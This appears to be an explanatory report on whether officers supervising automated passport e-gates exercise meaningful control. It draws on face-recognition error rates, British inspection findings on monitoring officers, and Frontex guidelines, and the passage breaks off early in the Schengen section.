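# Human supervision of automated border gates and other identity systems: does it give real control?

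## How an automated gate checks identity and where an officer can step in

An automated border gate, or e-gate, lets a traveller cross a border without waiting for an officer's decision. It reads a passport or retrieves a stored record, compares the traveller's face with the photograph in it, and opens if every check passes. Britain introduced its gates, called ePassport gates, in 2008, and more than 260 million passengers had used them by July 2020, according to Neal's *An inspection of ePassport gates* (2022). Many countries in the Schengen area, the group of European states without routine checks at their shared borders, run similar systems.

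One monitoring officer (called an "operator" in European guidelines) typically watches several gates at once, from a desk or on a screen, while other staff deal with the travellers whom the gates turn away. The practical question is whether the monitoring officer can notice a gate's mistake in time to stop it.

Where an officer can step in depends on which mistake the system makes. A false non-match occurs when the system fails to recognise that two images show the same person, so the gate stays closed to the passport's rightful holder. If the system instead accepts two different people as the same person, the error is a false match, and the gate opens for an impostor. Both are errors of verification, a one-to-one comparison to check that the traveller is the person in the document. Identification, a one-to-many search to find who someone is in a database or watchlist, has its own errors.

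### From the passport reader to the door

Frontex, the European Union's border agency, describes four tasks for an e-gate in its *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015). The gate checks that the document is genuine, checks that the traveller is its rightful holder, queries border records, and applies fixed rules on who may cross. The order of these tasks varies between installations.

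In a common sequence, the traveller lays the passport face down on a reader. The reader examines the page optically, scans the machine-readable characters at the bottom, and uses them to compute a key that unlocks the passport's chip. It then checks the issuing country's digital signature on the chip's contents, confirms that the certificate behind the signature is still valid, and compares the details on the chip with the printed ones. With some passports, the reader also sends the chip a cryptographic challenge to detect whether a forger has swapped in a different chip.

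By this point the gate has good evidence that the document is genuine, but no evidence that the traveller is its owner. The records check doesn't provide any either. It searches databases such as the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on people and property, for the passport and the person named in it. Someone using the genuine passport of a person with a clean record therefore passes this check. In a gate that takes no fingerprints, only the face comparison links the traveller to the name in the passport.

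For that comparison, a camera photographs the traveller, and software finds the face and lines it up. The photograph has to meet limits on pose, lighting, blur, expression and anything covering the face. Patrick Grother, who tests these algorithms at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these limits a "capture envelope" in *Face Recognition* (2026). He puts the limit for a head turned to the side at about five degrees. The software then converts each face into a list of numbers, called a template. The similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two templates (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, 2024). If the score reaches a preset threshold, the system treats the two images as the same person, and the door opens provided the other checks have passed.

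Face recognition algorithms do not share a common scale for their scores. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. One from 2024 returned 6,803.72 and one from 2025 returned 0.4118, and both results were strong matches. An officer would learn nothing from a score without knowing the algorithm's threshold.

The gate's design also affects when an officer can step in. A single-door gate has one barrier, while a double-door gate has an entry and an exit barrier that enclose the traveller during the checks. This gives an officer who can lock the doors a moment to do so. Once the last door opens, officers can only intervene in the arrivals hall.

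### What the threshold trades

Comparisons of different people and comparisons of the same person each produce a range of scores, and the two ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. For a threshold T, the false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that score T or higher. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that score below T. Raising T lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. NIST (2019) notes that, at the extreme, the false match rate goes to zero and the false non-match rate to one. At that setting, the gate rejects everyone.

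The research system that Mueller and colleagues used gave scores between −0.1 and 1 and counted any score above 0.3 as a match. Raising that threshold to 0.5 would keep out some impostors who would otherwise be admitted, but also some genuine travellers whose passport photographs are old or poor. Grother describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to implement a policy. A person therefore does decide how much risk of admitting impostors to accept in exchange for shorter queues, but that person is rarely the officer on duty and decides long before any particular traveller arrives.

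NIST tests algorithms continuously. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a competing vendor's summary of the NIST table as it stood on 19 October 2026, covers 451 algorithms, one per developer. Four of the tests use photographs taken at borders:

| Photographs compared | False match rate held at | False non-match rate, best algorithm | False non-match rate, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photograph against a border photograph taken by an officer | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
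| The same, with the head angles differing by 45 degrees or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs, both taken by an officer | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph against one from an unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

An e-gate falls somewhere between these cases. The passport photograph is usually of good quality, like a visa photograph, but nobody aims the camera for the traveller. The best algorithms' figures differ from the median, and an airport may not use one of those algorithms, so the best figures may not apply to its gates. An algorithm's age also matters. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the Lennon photographs, and Grother lists the use of legacy algorithms as a risk in itself.

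A single false match rate also hides differences between groups. Grother reports results for one algorithm at a fixed threshold with a nominal rate of about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 for one region of birth to about 1 in 1,550 for another. An impostor who borrows a passport from someone of the same sex, age and origin is therefore more likely to be matched than the nominal rate suggests.

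### Reviewing refusals and catching wrong acceptances

When the gate refuses a traveller, it stays shut and refers them to an officer for a manual check. The officer knows that a decision is needed and about whom. With the traveller and passport present, the officer can ask questions, look at other documents or call a colleague, and can correct the result if the gate has made a false non-match.

When the gate wrongly accepts an impostor, there is no such signal, because the door opens as it does for everyone else. To catch the impostor, the monitoring officer has to pick out one traveller from a stream of accepted ones, compare two unfamiliar faces, decide that the machine is wrong, and act before the traveller has gone. British procedure splits the two tasks between a referrals officer and a monitoring officer, and Neal quotes a rule that the gates must not open without both.

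Software could in principle supply the missing prompt. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest that a tool might preselect the outputs a person should review. A gate could flag every acceptance that only just cleared the threshold, which would help with weak matches but do little against close relatives, whose scores are high. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, tested algorithms on 698 pairs of twins. Five of the most accurate accepted identical twins as the same person in at least 99.5% of comparisons, and same-sex fraternal twins in 78% to 85%. They found that a threshold high enough to exclude twins would push false non-matches to "operationally useless levels".

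Grother thinks twins and siblings are one of the few categories in which people may do better than algorithms, given good images. He rates algorithms far ahead on strangers' faces, especially when the person comparing them is tired, untrained or under time pressure, as at a border. A monitoring officer is therefore most likely to help in cases such as twins and siblings, which the algorithm scores as confident matches.

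A morph, which is a passport photograph blended from two faces, is harder for both the gate and the officer to detect. Morphs can get into passports because some countries accept photographs supplied by applicants. The passport is genuine and its photograph resembles the person using it. Specialised software can compare that photograph with the live image taken at the border, but an officer glancing at the same pair will see a likeness.

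### How far away the officer sits

The officer's position determines what they can see and do just after a gate wrongly accepts a traveller. An officer at a desk with a view of the gates can see the traveller's height, build, companions and any hesitation, and can call out or walk over. But it is hard to compare a small photograph with a person who is several metres away and turned towards a camera.

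An officer who watches a screen and cannot see the gates depends on what the system displays. If it shows the live and passport photographs side by side, the officer may be able to compare faces better on the screen than at the desk. To stop someone, the officer needs a remote lock or a colleague near the gates who responds at once.

An officer in an off-site room sees the same pictures as an officer on site but cannot walk into the hall. Every intervention depends on a network link and on other people, each of whom has to understand which traveller is meant. Working far from the gates therefore takes away most of the officer's ability to act on a suspected impostor, but little of the information needed to spot one.

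### A million crossings

To illustrate how often each task arises, assume that 1,000,000 people use a bank of gates and 10 of them are impostors, each with a genuine passport that belongs to someone else. Also assume a false match rate of 0.1% and a false non-match rate of 5%.

The gates then refuse about 50,000 genuine travellers (5% of 999,990) and accept 0.01 impostors (0.1% of 10), or one per hundred million crossings. The assumed error rates are worse than the best NIST results. At a false non-match rate of 0.14%, wrongful referrals would fall to about 1,400. At the median kiosk rate, they would exceed 130,000.

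The 0.1% needs more scrutiny, because a published false match rate usually describes people who are not trying to pass as someone else. Frontex defines the rate on the assumption of "passive impostor attempts". A real impostor can choose a passport whose photograph resembles them, and the false match rate for such lookalikes is higher, with identical twins as the upper limit. If it is 5%, the gates accept 0.5 of the 10 impostors, or one for every two million crossings.

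| Impostors | Assumed false match rate | Accepted, out of 10 | Accepted travellers for each accepted impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 0.01 | about 95 million |
| Lookalikes | 5% | 0.5 | about 1.9 million |
| Identical twins | 99.6% | 9.96 | about 95,000 |

The monitoring officer may still matter even though this calculation leaves almost nothing to catch. The number of impostors accepted rises in proportion to the number who try, which nobody knows because those who get through are not counted. If a thousand lookalikes tried instead of ten, the gates would accept 50. The calculation also assumes that the gates work as configured. A software fault or a wrongly set threshold could admit many people in an hour, and an officer might well notice that sooner than a single good lookalike.

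### What rarity does to the person watching

Under the lookalike assumption, about one in every 5,000 refused travellers a referrals officer meets is an impostor. That is rare enough for the officer to come to assume that refusals are false alarms. The rate for the monitoring officer is one in 1.9 million, so that officer could work for years without meeting an impostor.

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, described by Mueller and colleagues, people missed about a quarter of mismatched face pairs when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly half when only 10% were. Even 10% is hundreds of times the rate among referrals in the example above, so the experiment suggests that rarity increases misses but can't be used to estimate the miss rate at the border. People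 also become less likely to detect rare events the longer they keep watch, which is called the vigilance decrement.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. Automation bias means giving the machine's answer too much weight in one's own judgement. Sterz and colleagues point out that paying less attention to a reliable system is in one sense rational, which makes complacency hard to correct by telling people to concentrate.

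A simple percentage of correct answers combines sensitivity, which is how well a person tells two cases apart, with criterion, which is how readily they give one answer rather than the other. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of impostors the officer stops, F is the share of genuine travellers the officer stops, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. An officer who stops 60% of impostors and 20% of genuine travellers has a d′ of about 1.1, as does one who stops 30% of impostors and 5% of genuine travellers. The second officer is just as good at telling them apart but needs more evidence before stopping someone. An algorithm's threshold is its criterion. Rare impostors, a long queue or a supervisor who dislikes interruptions can make an officer less willing to stop people without reducing the officer's sensitivity.

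Feedback might correct the drift, but the two tasks also differ in how much feedback they give the officer. Questioning a referred traveller usually settles who they are, so the officer finds out whether the refusal was right. When the monitoring officer lets an impostor pass, nothing happens afterwards to reveal the mistake, so the officer cannot learn from it and the agency cannot count it. A month without an override, meaning a human action that reverses or stops the system's decision, could mean that the gate made no errors or that the officer had stopped looking. To tell which, someone has to send known impostors through and record how many the officer stops.

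### When supervision amounts to control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it expressed the demand that people stay in charge of decisions to use lethal force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that such control requires more than a person's presence. Someone can be in the loop and still lack the information or options to affect what matters, as when the task is, in a phrase they take from Horowitz and Scharre, "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". When a gate accepts the wrong person, the monitoring officer gets no signal to respond to.

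One philosophical account of meaningful human control gives two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Tracing requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one human involved in the system's design or operation. For an e-gate, that human could be the official who chose the match threshold. A gate might therefore meet the tracing condition even if the officer beside it controls nothing, so evidence about its designers would not settle whether the officer is a safeguard.

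Sterz and colleagues put the supervising person at the centre. In their account that person is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A disconnected stop button is only a "pseudo-option";
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help;
- self-control, which includes being able to keep one's attention on the task. They give the example of a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders;
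- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

The first three together make someone morally responsible for the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with a drone crash, suggests that supervisors sense this. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment concerns how people perceive their role and does not show how many crashes a better role would prevent.

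Based on these conditions, this report's working definition of meaningful control for border gates and similar systems is supervision by a person who has the information, time, skill, authority and means to change a wrong outcome. The definition includes self-control under time, which covers both the hours an officer spends on watch and the seconds available for each decision. It includes intentions under authority, because what an organisation permits and punishes shapes what its officers try to do. Sterz and colleagues note that a person who has to file a report after each override may stop overriding.

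| Question | Reviewing a refusal | Catching a wrong acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Information: what can the officer see that bears on the decision? | The traveller, the passport and the fact of the refusal | The view from the desk or screen, with no sign of whom to check |
| Time: how long does the officer have, and after how long on watch? | As long as the queue allows | The moments before the traveller walks away |
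| Skill: can the officer judge the cases that the algorithm gets wrong? | Questions and other documents can make up for weak face matching | The judgement rests almost wholly on the face |
| Authority: may the officer contradict the machine without penalty? | Yes, since deciding is the job | Depends on local rules and on pressure to keep the queue moving |
| Means: what can the officer physically do? | Hold or release someone who has already stopped | Use a lock, a stop button or a colleague close enough to help |

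Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and the same level can be enough in one setting and too little in another. But meeting one of the five requirements well does not make up for missing another. An officer who recognises an impostor but cannot lock the gate will not stop that traveller, nor will an officer who can lock it but has no reason to look up.

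## British ePassport gates: what inspectors saw monitoring officers do

Border Force, the part of the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry) that runs passport control, gives officers three jobs around its ePassport gates. A roving officer works in front of the gates and watches the queue for children travelling alone, possible trafficking victims and anyone else who needs a closer look. A monitoring officer watches the gates themselves, mainly on screens. A referrals officer sits at a passport desk and deals with travellers the gates reject. Airports also supply hosts, who are not officers, to direct people to the right queue and show them how to use the passport reader.

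Most of the evidence on how monitoring officers work comes from the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, whose office is required by law to inspect the Home Office's border work. Inspectors watched the gates at Stansted in November 2017 for Bolt's *An Inspection of Border Force Operations at Stansted Airport* (2018). Neal examined the gates nationally between June 2020 and January 2021, almost entirely by video call because of the pandemic. In May 2023 inspectors visited Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted for Neal's *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (2024).

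### What the rules ask of the monitoring officer

The Home Office's partly redacted *E-passport gates* (2019) sets out the operating procedures. The gates will not work unless an authorised user has logged in to the monitoring terminal, but this does not ensure that anyone is watching the screen.

The procedures describe the monitoring officer as a trained officer who "can and should override the system", "not a 'machine minder'". The officer can reject a traveller in the gate, or stop one the gate has accepted and send them to the referrals officer. If the queue is too heavy to do this and keep watching, the officer should ask the traveller to wait. At the start of a session the officer checks that the manual controls open and close the gates. Any single gate can be disabled from a menu on the terminal.

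The monitoring officer also has all the responsibilities of an officer at a passport desk, including looking out for impostors, trafficking, customs offences, terrorism and children at risk. But an officer at a desk meets travellers one at a time and can talk to them.

The procedures recommend that officers work for no more than 30 minutes at a time, and never for more than an hour. Frontex also recommends a 30-minute maximum. Under the procedures, officers will not be held responsible for "gates system errors or failures", but this leaves unclear who is responsible when both the gate and the officer let an impostor through.

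The written guidance gives the monitoring officer the authority to override the gate and some means of doing so. But Neal reports that a separate guide, for ports with five gates or fewer, forbids officers to leave the monitoring booth to speak to passengers, because doing so is a security risk and leaves the other four gates unwatched. An officer who follows this guide can stop someone only by using the terminal's controls, calling out, or going through a colleague.

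### Leave to enter without an officer's decision

British and Irish citizens need no permission to enter Britain, so the gate only has to confirm who they are. Most other people need "leave to enter", which an officer at a desk traditionally granted after asking questions. Since 2019, visitors from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States have obtained leave by passing through a gate. This leave lasts six months and bars them from working or claiming public funds. After Britain left the European Union, the government applied the same rules to European visitors.

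No officer decides to admit these visitors. A monitoring officer who stops one after the door has opened is in effect reversing an admission.

The arrangement can also lead to wrong acceptances when a traveller's face matches their passport. In guidance that Neal examined, the Home Office warned that the gates could not distinguish ordinary visitors from people who needed an officer's specific permission, such as those coming for certain kinds of work. Someone in that group could walk through on their own passport and enter on the wrong terms, and a monitoring officer who compared their face with the passport photo would have found nothing wrong. The guidance covered what to do if travellers noticed the mistake and came back.

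The gates now catch some of these cases. Government guidance updated in November 2026, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, lists a missing digital permission as a common reason for referral.

The 2019 order covers only actual nationals of a listed country, so on its wording an impostor from elsewhere gains no lawful leave to enter when the gate opens, even though they have then cleared passport control.

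### What the officer watches for

At Stansted in 2017, monitoring officers sat or stood at desks beyond the gates. Each had two screens, each showing three images for each of five gates, or 30 images in all. The officers did not have a clear line of sight to every gate, and Bolt noted that they could not interact directly with the people using the gates.

That year, Border Force doubled the number of gates per officer at larger ports, from five to ten, after an evaluation aimed at automating many of the officer's decisions. Neal quotes its reasoning that officers would be "doing less with each gate so that more gates can be monitored concurrently".

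Neal lists three main tasks that remained for monitoring officers at these ports: making sure only one person enters a gate at a time, dealing with watchlist matches, and logging technical faults. The list does not include comparing the traveller's face with the passport photograph, even though the operating procedures tell officers to be vigilant for people posing as eligible passengers. According to the Jersey Evening Post's report on the 2018 inspection, staff at Stansted said the main purpose of the job was to prevent tailgating and crude tricks such as holding a photograph up to the camera.

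New monitoring officers learned this narrow role on the job in about an hour, from colleagues called superusers, who had extra responsibility for the gates. Superusers told inspectors that they had been trained several years earlier and had received no refresher since. No central course covered any of the three gate jobs.

Some customs staff and counter-terrorism police told inspectors that when they had an alert on an arriving passenger, the only way to be sure of identifying that person was to send one of their own staff to watch beside the monitoring officer. Unlike a monitoring officer looking for an unknown impostor, these staff knew whom they were looking for.

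Officers do catch mistakes that are easy to see. After Heathrow's operator withdrew its hosts at the end of August 2020, passengers carrying babies began to enter the gates, which the rules forbid. Border Force told Neal that an officer had stopped the passenger each time. It still considered the problem serious enough to close the Terminal 2 gates on 13 September, and reopened them two days later after the airport supplied more staff. An officer can spot a baby at a glance on the camera above the gate, but has to compare a traveller's face with the passport photograph deliberately to notice that they differ.

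### Stints of up to two hours and more

Monitoring officers told inspectors in 2020–21 that they rarely kept to the time limits. One had worked for up to three hours at a stretch. Another said, "3 or 4 hours is fine. I still feel effective", while a third found it difficult to concentrate after two. Neal recommended that Border Force enforce its own one-hour maximum.

The Home Office accepted this recommendation. Its *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates* (2022) said that the department had reissued the instructions to managers and would monitor compliance through its assurance checks. By May 2023 the Home Office had marked the recommendation as closed.

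That same month, officers at all three airports told inspectors that they regularly worked for more than an hour at a time. At Stansted, inspectors observed stints of one hour and 45 minutes, and officers said that managers routinely rostered them for an average of 90 minutes, which itself broke the rule. An officer at Luton reported having been on the gates for almost two hours. Staff there said that managers often diverted the relief officer to other work because the airport was so busy. Luton's past deployment lists also showed that stints of more than an hour were common.

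Neal concluded that long stints made officers tired and less effective. Psychological research on the vigilance decrement makes this plausible, but the inspectors did not measure how many errors officers caught early and late in a stint. The officer who still felt effective after three or four hours could have been mistaken, since monitoring officers rarely learn what they have missed.

### Blind spots, radios and faults

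Conditions differed among the three airports in 2023. At Heathrow Terminal 4, monitoring officers had an unobstructed view of the gates and the queue, and sat next to the referrals officer. Neal found that officers at Stansted could also see the gates clearly, in contrast to Bolt's finding there in 2017. At Luton, the desks stood behind and to one side of the gates. Officers could see ten gates directly, but the other five were set at a right angle and out of sight, so officers relied entirely on screens to monitor them.

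Communications were best at Luton, where the monitoring, roving and referrals officers all had radios and could reach one another immediately. At Stansted, three monitoring officers shared one radio and shouted messages to each other within earshot of passengers. At Heathrow, neither of the monitoring officers inspectors observed carried a radio. They had a desk telephone for calling the duty manager but would shout or wave to the roving officer, and they could not watch their screens while looking up for a colleague's wave.

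Help could be slow to arrive. In one incident at Heathrow, a passenger flagged by Home Office systems reached a referrals officer who had no radio or desk telephone. The officer had to leave the desk to deal with the alert and did not tell the duty manager, so the monitoring officer called the control room on his own mobile phone. Eight minutes passed before a manager reached the desk and asked, "Did somebody call?" This passenger had already stopped, but someone whom a gate had wrongly accepted could have left the hall long before the manager arrived.

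Supervision can also fail when several people share it, because each may assume that someone else is checking. At Heathrow, inspectors watched a roving officer for 20 minutes and saw no contact with passengers or with the other gate officers. When asked whether the job included spotting unaccompanied children, the officer said the monitoring officer would pick that up, but Border Force gives that task to the roving officer at ports of that size.

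Technical faults also took up the monitoring officers' attention. The gates at Stansted broke down four times in two hours. One fault took two minutes to fix, and the longest put a bank of five gates out of action for about 15 minutes. Officers had to log each fault and try to restart the equipment, which Neal saw as a distraction from their security work. In the earlier inspection, officers had complained of waiting ten minutes or more on the phone to report a fault, while the other gates can keep admitting travellers.

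### The door that stuck open

During the 2023 visits, inspectors saw the exit doors of one gate jam open, so that anyone could have walked through without a check. A monitoring officer noticed at once, left the desk and stopped the passenger who had just come through. The officer asked another monitoring officer whether the system had correctly granted that passenger entry. It had, so the passenger went on and the officer returned to the desk.

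Border Force guidance advises monitoring officers not to leave their station. The inspectors still praised the officer, and Neal concluded that the quick response had prevented a potential "control breach", Border Force's term for a gate letting someone through in error.

The officer succeeded largely because of where the desk was. An officer in an off-site room would have had to send a colleague, which could easily have taken too long given the poor communications inspectors found at Heathrow.

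Having a second monitoring officer also mattered, because one could confront the passenger while the other checked the system's record. A lone officer would have had to choose between following the passenger and staying at the terminal to check whether there was a reason to follow. If ten gates each take 15 seconds per traveller, 40 people pass through every minute that a lone officer is away.

This is good evidence that a nearby officer can stop someone within seconds of their leaving a gate. It is much weaker evidence that an officer would catch an impostor, because an open door is easier to notice than a false match and the officer didn't have to judge whether two faces matched. The passenger also turned out to be entitled to enter.

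### A cousin's passport

During the Stansted inspection in November 2017, inspectors saw a gate make a false match, admitting a woman who was using her cousin's passport, the Jersey Evening Post reported. The cousin then tried to enter with the first woman's passport, and two gates refused her. When the first woman went back to hand over the correct passport, a monitoring officer noticed, intercepted them both and sent them to a staffed desk. The swap appeared to be accidental.

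The Home Office cited the incident as proof that supervision worked, because an officer was there to intervene. The officer did recognise a problem and act on it, but on this account only after the gates had refused the second woman twice and the first had walked back towards them. The two refusals and the visible exchange of passports gave the officer a signal that was missing when the first woman passed through.

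A deliberate impostor would be unlikely to provide that signal. Someone travelling alone on a cousin's passport, for example, would have no companion for the gates to refuse and no reason to turn back. The incident shows that a monitoring officer can respond to the aftermath of a false match, but the account gives no sign that anyone noticed the false match itself.

### One or two seconds per traveller

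A simple calculation shows how little time a monitoring officer has for each face. Suppose that *G* gates are in constant use and each takes *t* seconds per traveller. Together they process *G* ÷ *t* travellers per second. If *M* officers are watching, they have *M* seconds of attention to give in each second of real time. Dividing attention by travellers gives:

attention per crossing = transaction time × officers ÷ gates

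Luton has 15 gates and up to two monitoring officers. If each crossing takes 15 seconds, one traveller passes every second. Two officers then have two seconds for each traveller, and one officer has one second.

The Home Office has said publicly only that the checks take "a matter of seconds". DM News, a news site, gives 10 to 20 seconds per passenger once they reach the gate. This is not an official measurement, but it provides a range to use in place of the single assumed figure:

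| Arrangement | Attention per crossing at 10 seconds | At 15 seconds | At 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer, 5 gates (the limit before 2017) | 2.0 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| One officer, 10 gates (the limit from 2017) | 1.0 second | 1.5 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Two officers, 15 gates (Luton) | 1.3 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| One officer, 15 gates (Luton) | 0.7 seconds | 1.0 second | 1.3 seconds |

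Three officers monitoring Stansted's 30 gates have the same time for each transaction as one officer monitoring ten. Doubling the number of gates per officer in 2017 halved that time, however long a transaction actually takes.

These averages apply when the gates are busy. Officers have longer between flights or when travellers are slow to step forward. But the formula assumes that officers only look at travellers, so logging faults and acknowledging alarms leaves them less time than calculated. Limited time matters less for detecting problems such as tailgating, because the gate sounds an alarm and an officer can see several gates at a glance, but comparing a live face with a photograph requires attention to one traveller at a time.

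Officers can also divide their time unevenly. An officer with an average of one second per traveller could study one person in ten for ten seconds and ignore the other nine. If the officer chose people at random and recognised 60% of the impostors among them, the overall detection rate would be 6%. The 60% is an assumption, and experiments on face matching give a better idea of what people achieve under time pressure. But even an officer who never made a mistake would catch only 10% of impostors this way without some clue about whom to examine.

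### At the referrals desk

Border Force told referrals officers to always assume that a refused traveller might be an impostor. According to its guidance, up to 75% of refusals were for failed face recognition. Managers told inspectors in 2020–21 that they gave the referrals job to experienced officers where they could.

By 2023, many referrals were unrelated to face matching. At Luton and Stansted, Neal found that a large number involved European citizens who had once been refused the right to stay in Britain. Some had since been granted it, but the old refusals remained on Home Office systems, so the gates still sent these passengers to officers. Officers had to question each person referred for this reason, and often detained them briefly while making enquiries. Luton often needed up to four referrals officers, and Stansted had six on duty during the visit.

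These referrals use up officers' time. They also reduce the share of people at the desk who could be impostors, which is likely to strengthen the low-prevalence effect. The newer border computer system helps offset this by giving referrals officers a code explaining why the gate refused each traveller, so they can concentrate on the failed face matches if they choose.

Referrals officers also have their own face recognition equipment, which compares the traveller with the passport a second time. In 2020–21, officers told inspectors they used it regularly and thought it added real value. In 2023, inspectors did not see anyone use it at any of the three airports. Neal suggests that officers may have had little need for it if most referrals came from bad data. Officers may also have overstated their use of it in the earlier interviews, when inspectors couldn't watch them work.

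Officers did not always have control of the refused travellers at their desks. At Stansted, referrals officers who needed advice got up and knocked on the control room window behind them. Inspectors saw some officers leave the barriers at their desks unsecured, which gave travellers a chance to slip away.

The outdated records are still causing unnecessary stops. Tuckett's *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* (2026) found that Border Force had issued instructions in October 2025 on removing the records, but officers repeatedly raised the problem with inspectors, and few officers seemed to know the process existed.

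### What the Home Office's records could have shown

Staff told inspectors that the gates had let through some travellers who kept their face masks on during the pandemic. The Home Office replied in 2021 that it had not identified any passengers granted entry in error. One official said that there had been "a few reported incidents" and that every recorded case had involved the genuine passport holder, which the official took as evidence that the algorithm was working.

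A reasonable argument in the Home Office's favour is that a mask would have made an impostor more likely to end up at the referrals desk. Covering part of the face usually makes a match harder, and officials said that refusals had risen sharply because of masks. NIST tests that Neal cites found that even the best pre-pandemic algorithms failed to match between 5% and 50% of masked faces with photographs of the same person. The argument is weaker for newer algorithms, which officials acknowledged could reach the threshold from the area around the eyes alone.

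But the weight of the Home Office's statement that it had identified no one depends on what it could have identified. A handful of genuine cases is weak evidence. If there had been five, picked at random from all the masked travellers whom the gates accepted, finding no impostors among them would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an impostor rate as high as 45%. The true rate was surely far lower, but the cases can't be used to establish that. They were not a random sample either, since they included only people whom someone had noticed and reported.

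The Home Office's other records had the same weakness:

- Monitoring officers kept incident logs at their desks. Some were handwritten, many gave no outcome, and the Home Office could not supply a complete set for the five airports that inspectors chose. Even a perfect log would contain only what an officer had seen.
- The Home Office had recorded 60 control breaches since 2018, most of them caused by gate failure. The gates handled 51.9 million crossings in 2018 alone, so recorded breaches were extremely rare. But the published breakdown by cause does not separate a mechanical fault from a false match, and someone had to notice each breach before it could enter the count.
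- Monthly figures gave the share of travellers whom the gates refused, with a target of below 8%. Neal considered this rate a good indication of whether the gates were screening people properly. A very low rate might well be a warning sign, but the figure counts only refusals and cannot reveal how many of the accepted travellers were impostors.

Neal also asked how often the gates made mistakes at their existing threshold, which had not changed since 2013, but received no documents showing this. A document about a planned upgrade gave a false match rate of "around 0.01% (1 in 100,000 imposter attempts)", but 0.01% is 1 in 10,000. Officers at the gates knew even less, and some suspected that managers had lowered the threshold during the pandemic, which the Home Office denied.

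When the three airports moved to the new computer system in 2021, local managers also lost, for a time, the breakdown showing how many travellers had failed the face check. They received only weekly totals of passengers and referrals.

The Home Office could have gathered better evidence by checking the identities of a random sample of accepted masked travellers at a desk. It could also have tested the monitoring officers with volunteers carrying other people's passports. A Home Office spokeswoman said in 2018 that Border Force regularly checked the performance of the technology, but neither of Neal's inspections gives a detection rate for monitoring officers. In 2019 the department's analysts had already compared two groups of roving officers at Heathrow, one with special training and one without, and concluded that the training might be beneficial.

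### What has changed since 2023

In its 2024 reply to the re-inspection, the Home Office accepted that monitoring officers should work for no more than an hour and said that local managers would take steps to comply, "bearing in mind the need to maintain business delivery". That qualification matters because officers at Luton had said they broke the limit during busy periods. The Home Office only partially accepted the recommendation to give every gate officer a radio, and promised to review what each site needed. It set a target date of 31 March 2024 for both. It also said that it had introduced daily, weekly and monthly reports on each gate, which should help managers spot faults and patterns in refusals.

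No later inspection has checked whether monitoring officers now keep to the hour or have their own radios. Tuckett visited several ports between September 2025 and February 2026, including Heathrow and Luton, but examined decisions to refuse entry rather than supervision of the gates.

Some of his findings are still relevant to whether officers can act on a suspicion. Staff said that Border Force put managing queues ahead of this work, and that managers had pressed them to admit passengers whom they wanted to examine further. Tuckett concluded that some people were not examined even though officers thought they should be. Border Force's procedures authorise monitoring officers to stop a traveller the gate has accepted, but the same pressure could make them reluctant to do so.

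He also found that officers received little feedback on their refusals work. Of the 514 staff who answered a survey question about it, 352 had received none in the previous six months. Records were also poor. In a set of 9,271 refusals, 708 had no reason recorded, and one was dated in the year 6202. If Border Force cannot reliably say why it refused someone an officer questioned, it is unlikely to learn much from its records about people whom officers did not question.

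In July 2026 the government opened the gates to eight- and nine-year-olds. It estimated in *8 and 9 year olds now eligible to use egates* that this would make 1.5 million more children eligible over the following year. Children's faces change quickly, and 12- to 17-year-olds had the highest failure rate of any group when the gates first admitted them. Lowering the age limit is therefore likely to send more families to the referrals desk and give monitoring officers more children to watch for.

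Border Force also plans a "contactless" border that relies more on checks before travel. Tuckett found that Border Force had not yet worked out what officers would do at such a border, and his first recommendation was that it decide which face-to-face checks it still needs.

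## Schengen e-gates: the rules on supervision and the Entry/Exit System

In Britain, a monitoring officer's duties come from Border Force's own procedures. Schengen countries share a set of recommendations, Frontex's *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), and a law, the Schengen Borders Code, which governs checks at the area's external borders. The Code makes the supervising guard responsible for detecting fraud. The guidelines mostly cover how to respond to problems that the system reports, which do not include false matches.

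### Two officers at the gates

Experts from ten countries, including Britain, helped write Frontex's guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, but they separate what an agency "must" do from what it "should" do. One "must" is that an officer monitors every gate in use. Frontex bases this rule on the Schengen Borders Code, which makes border guards responsible for checking people at external borders.

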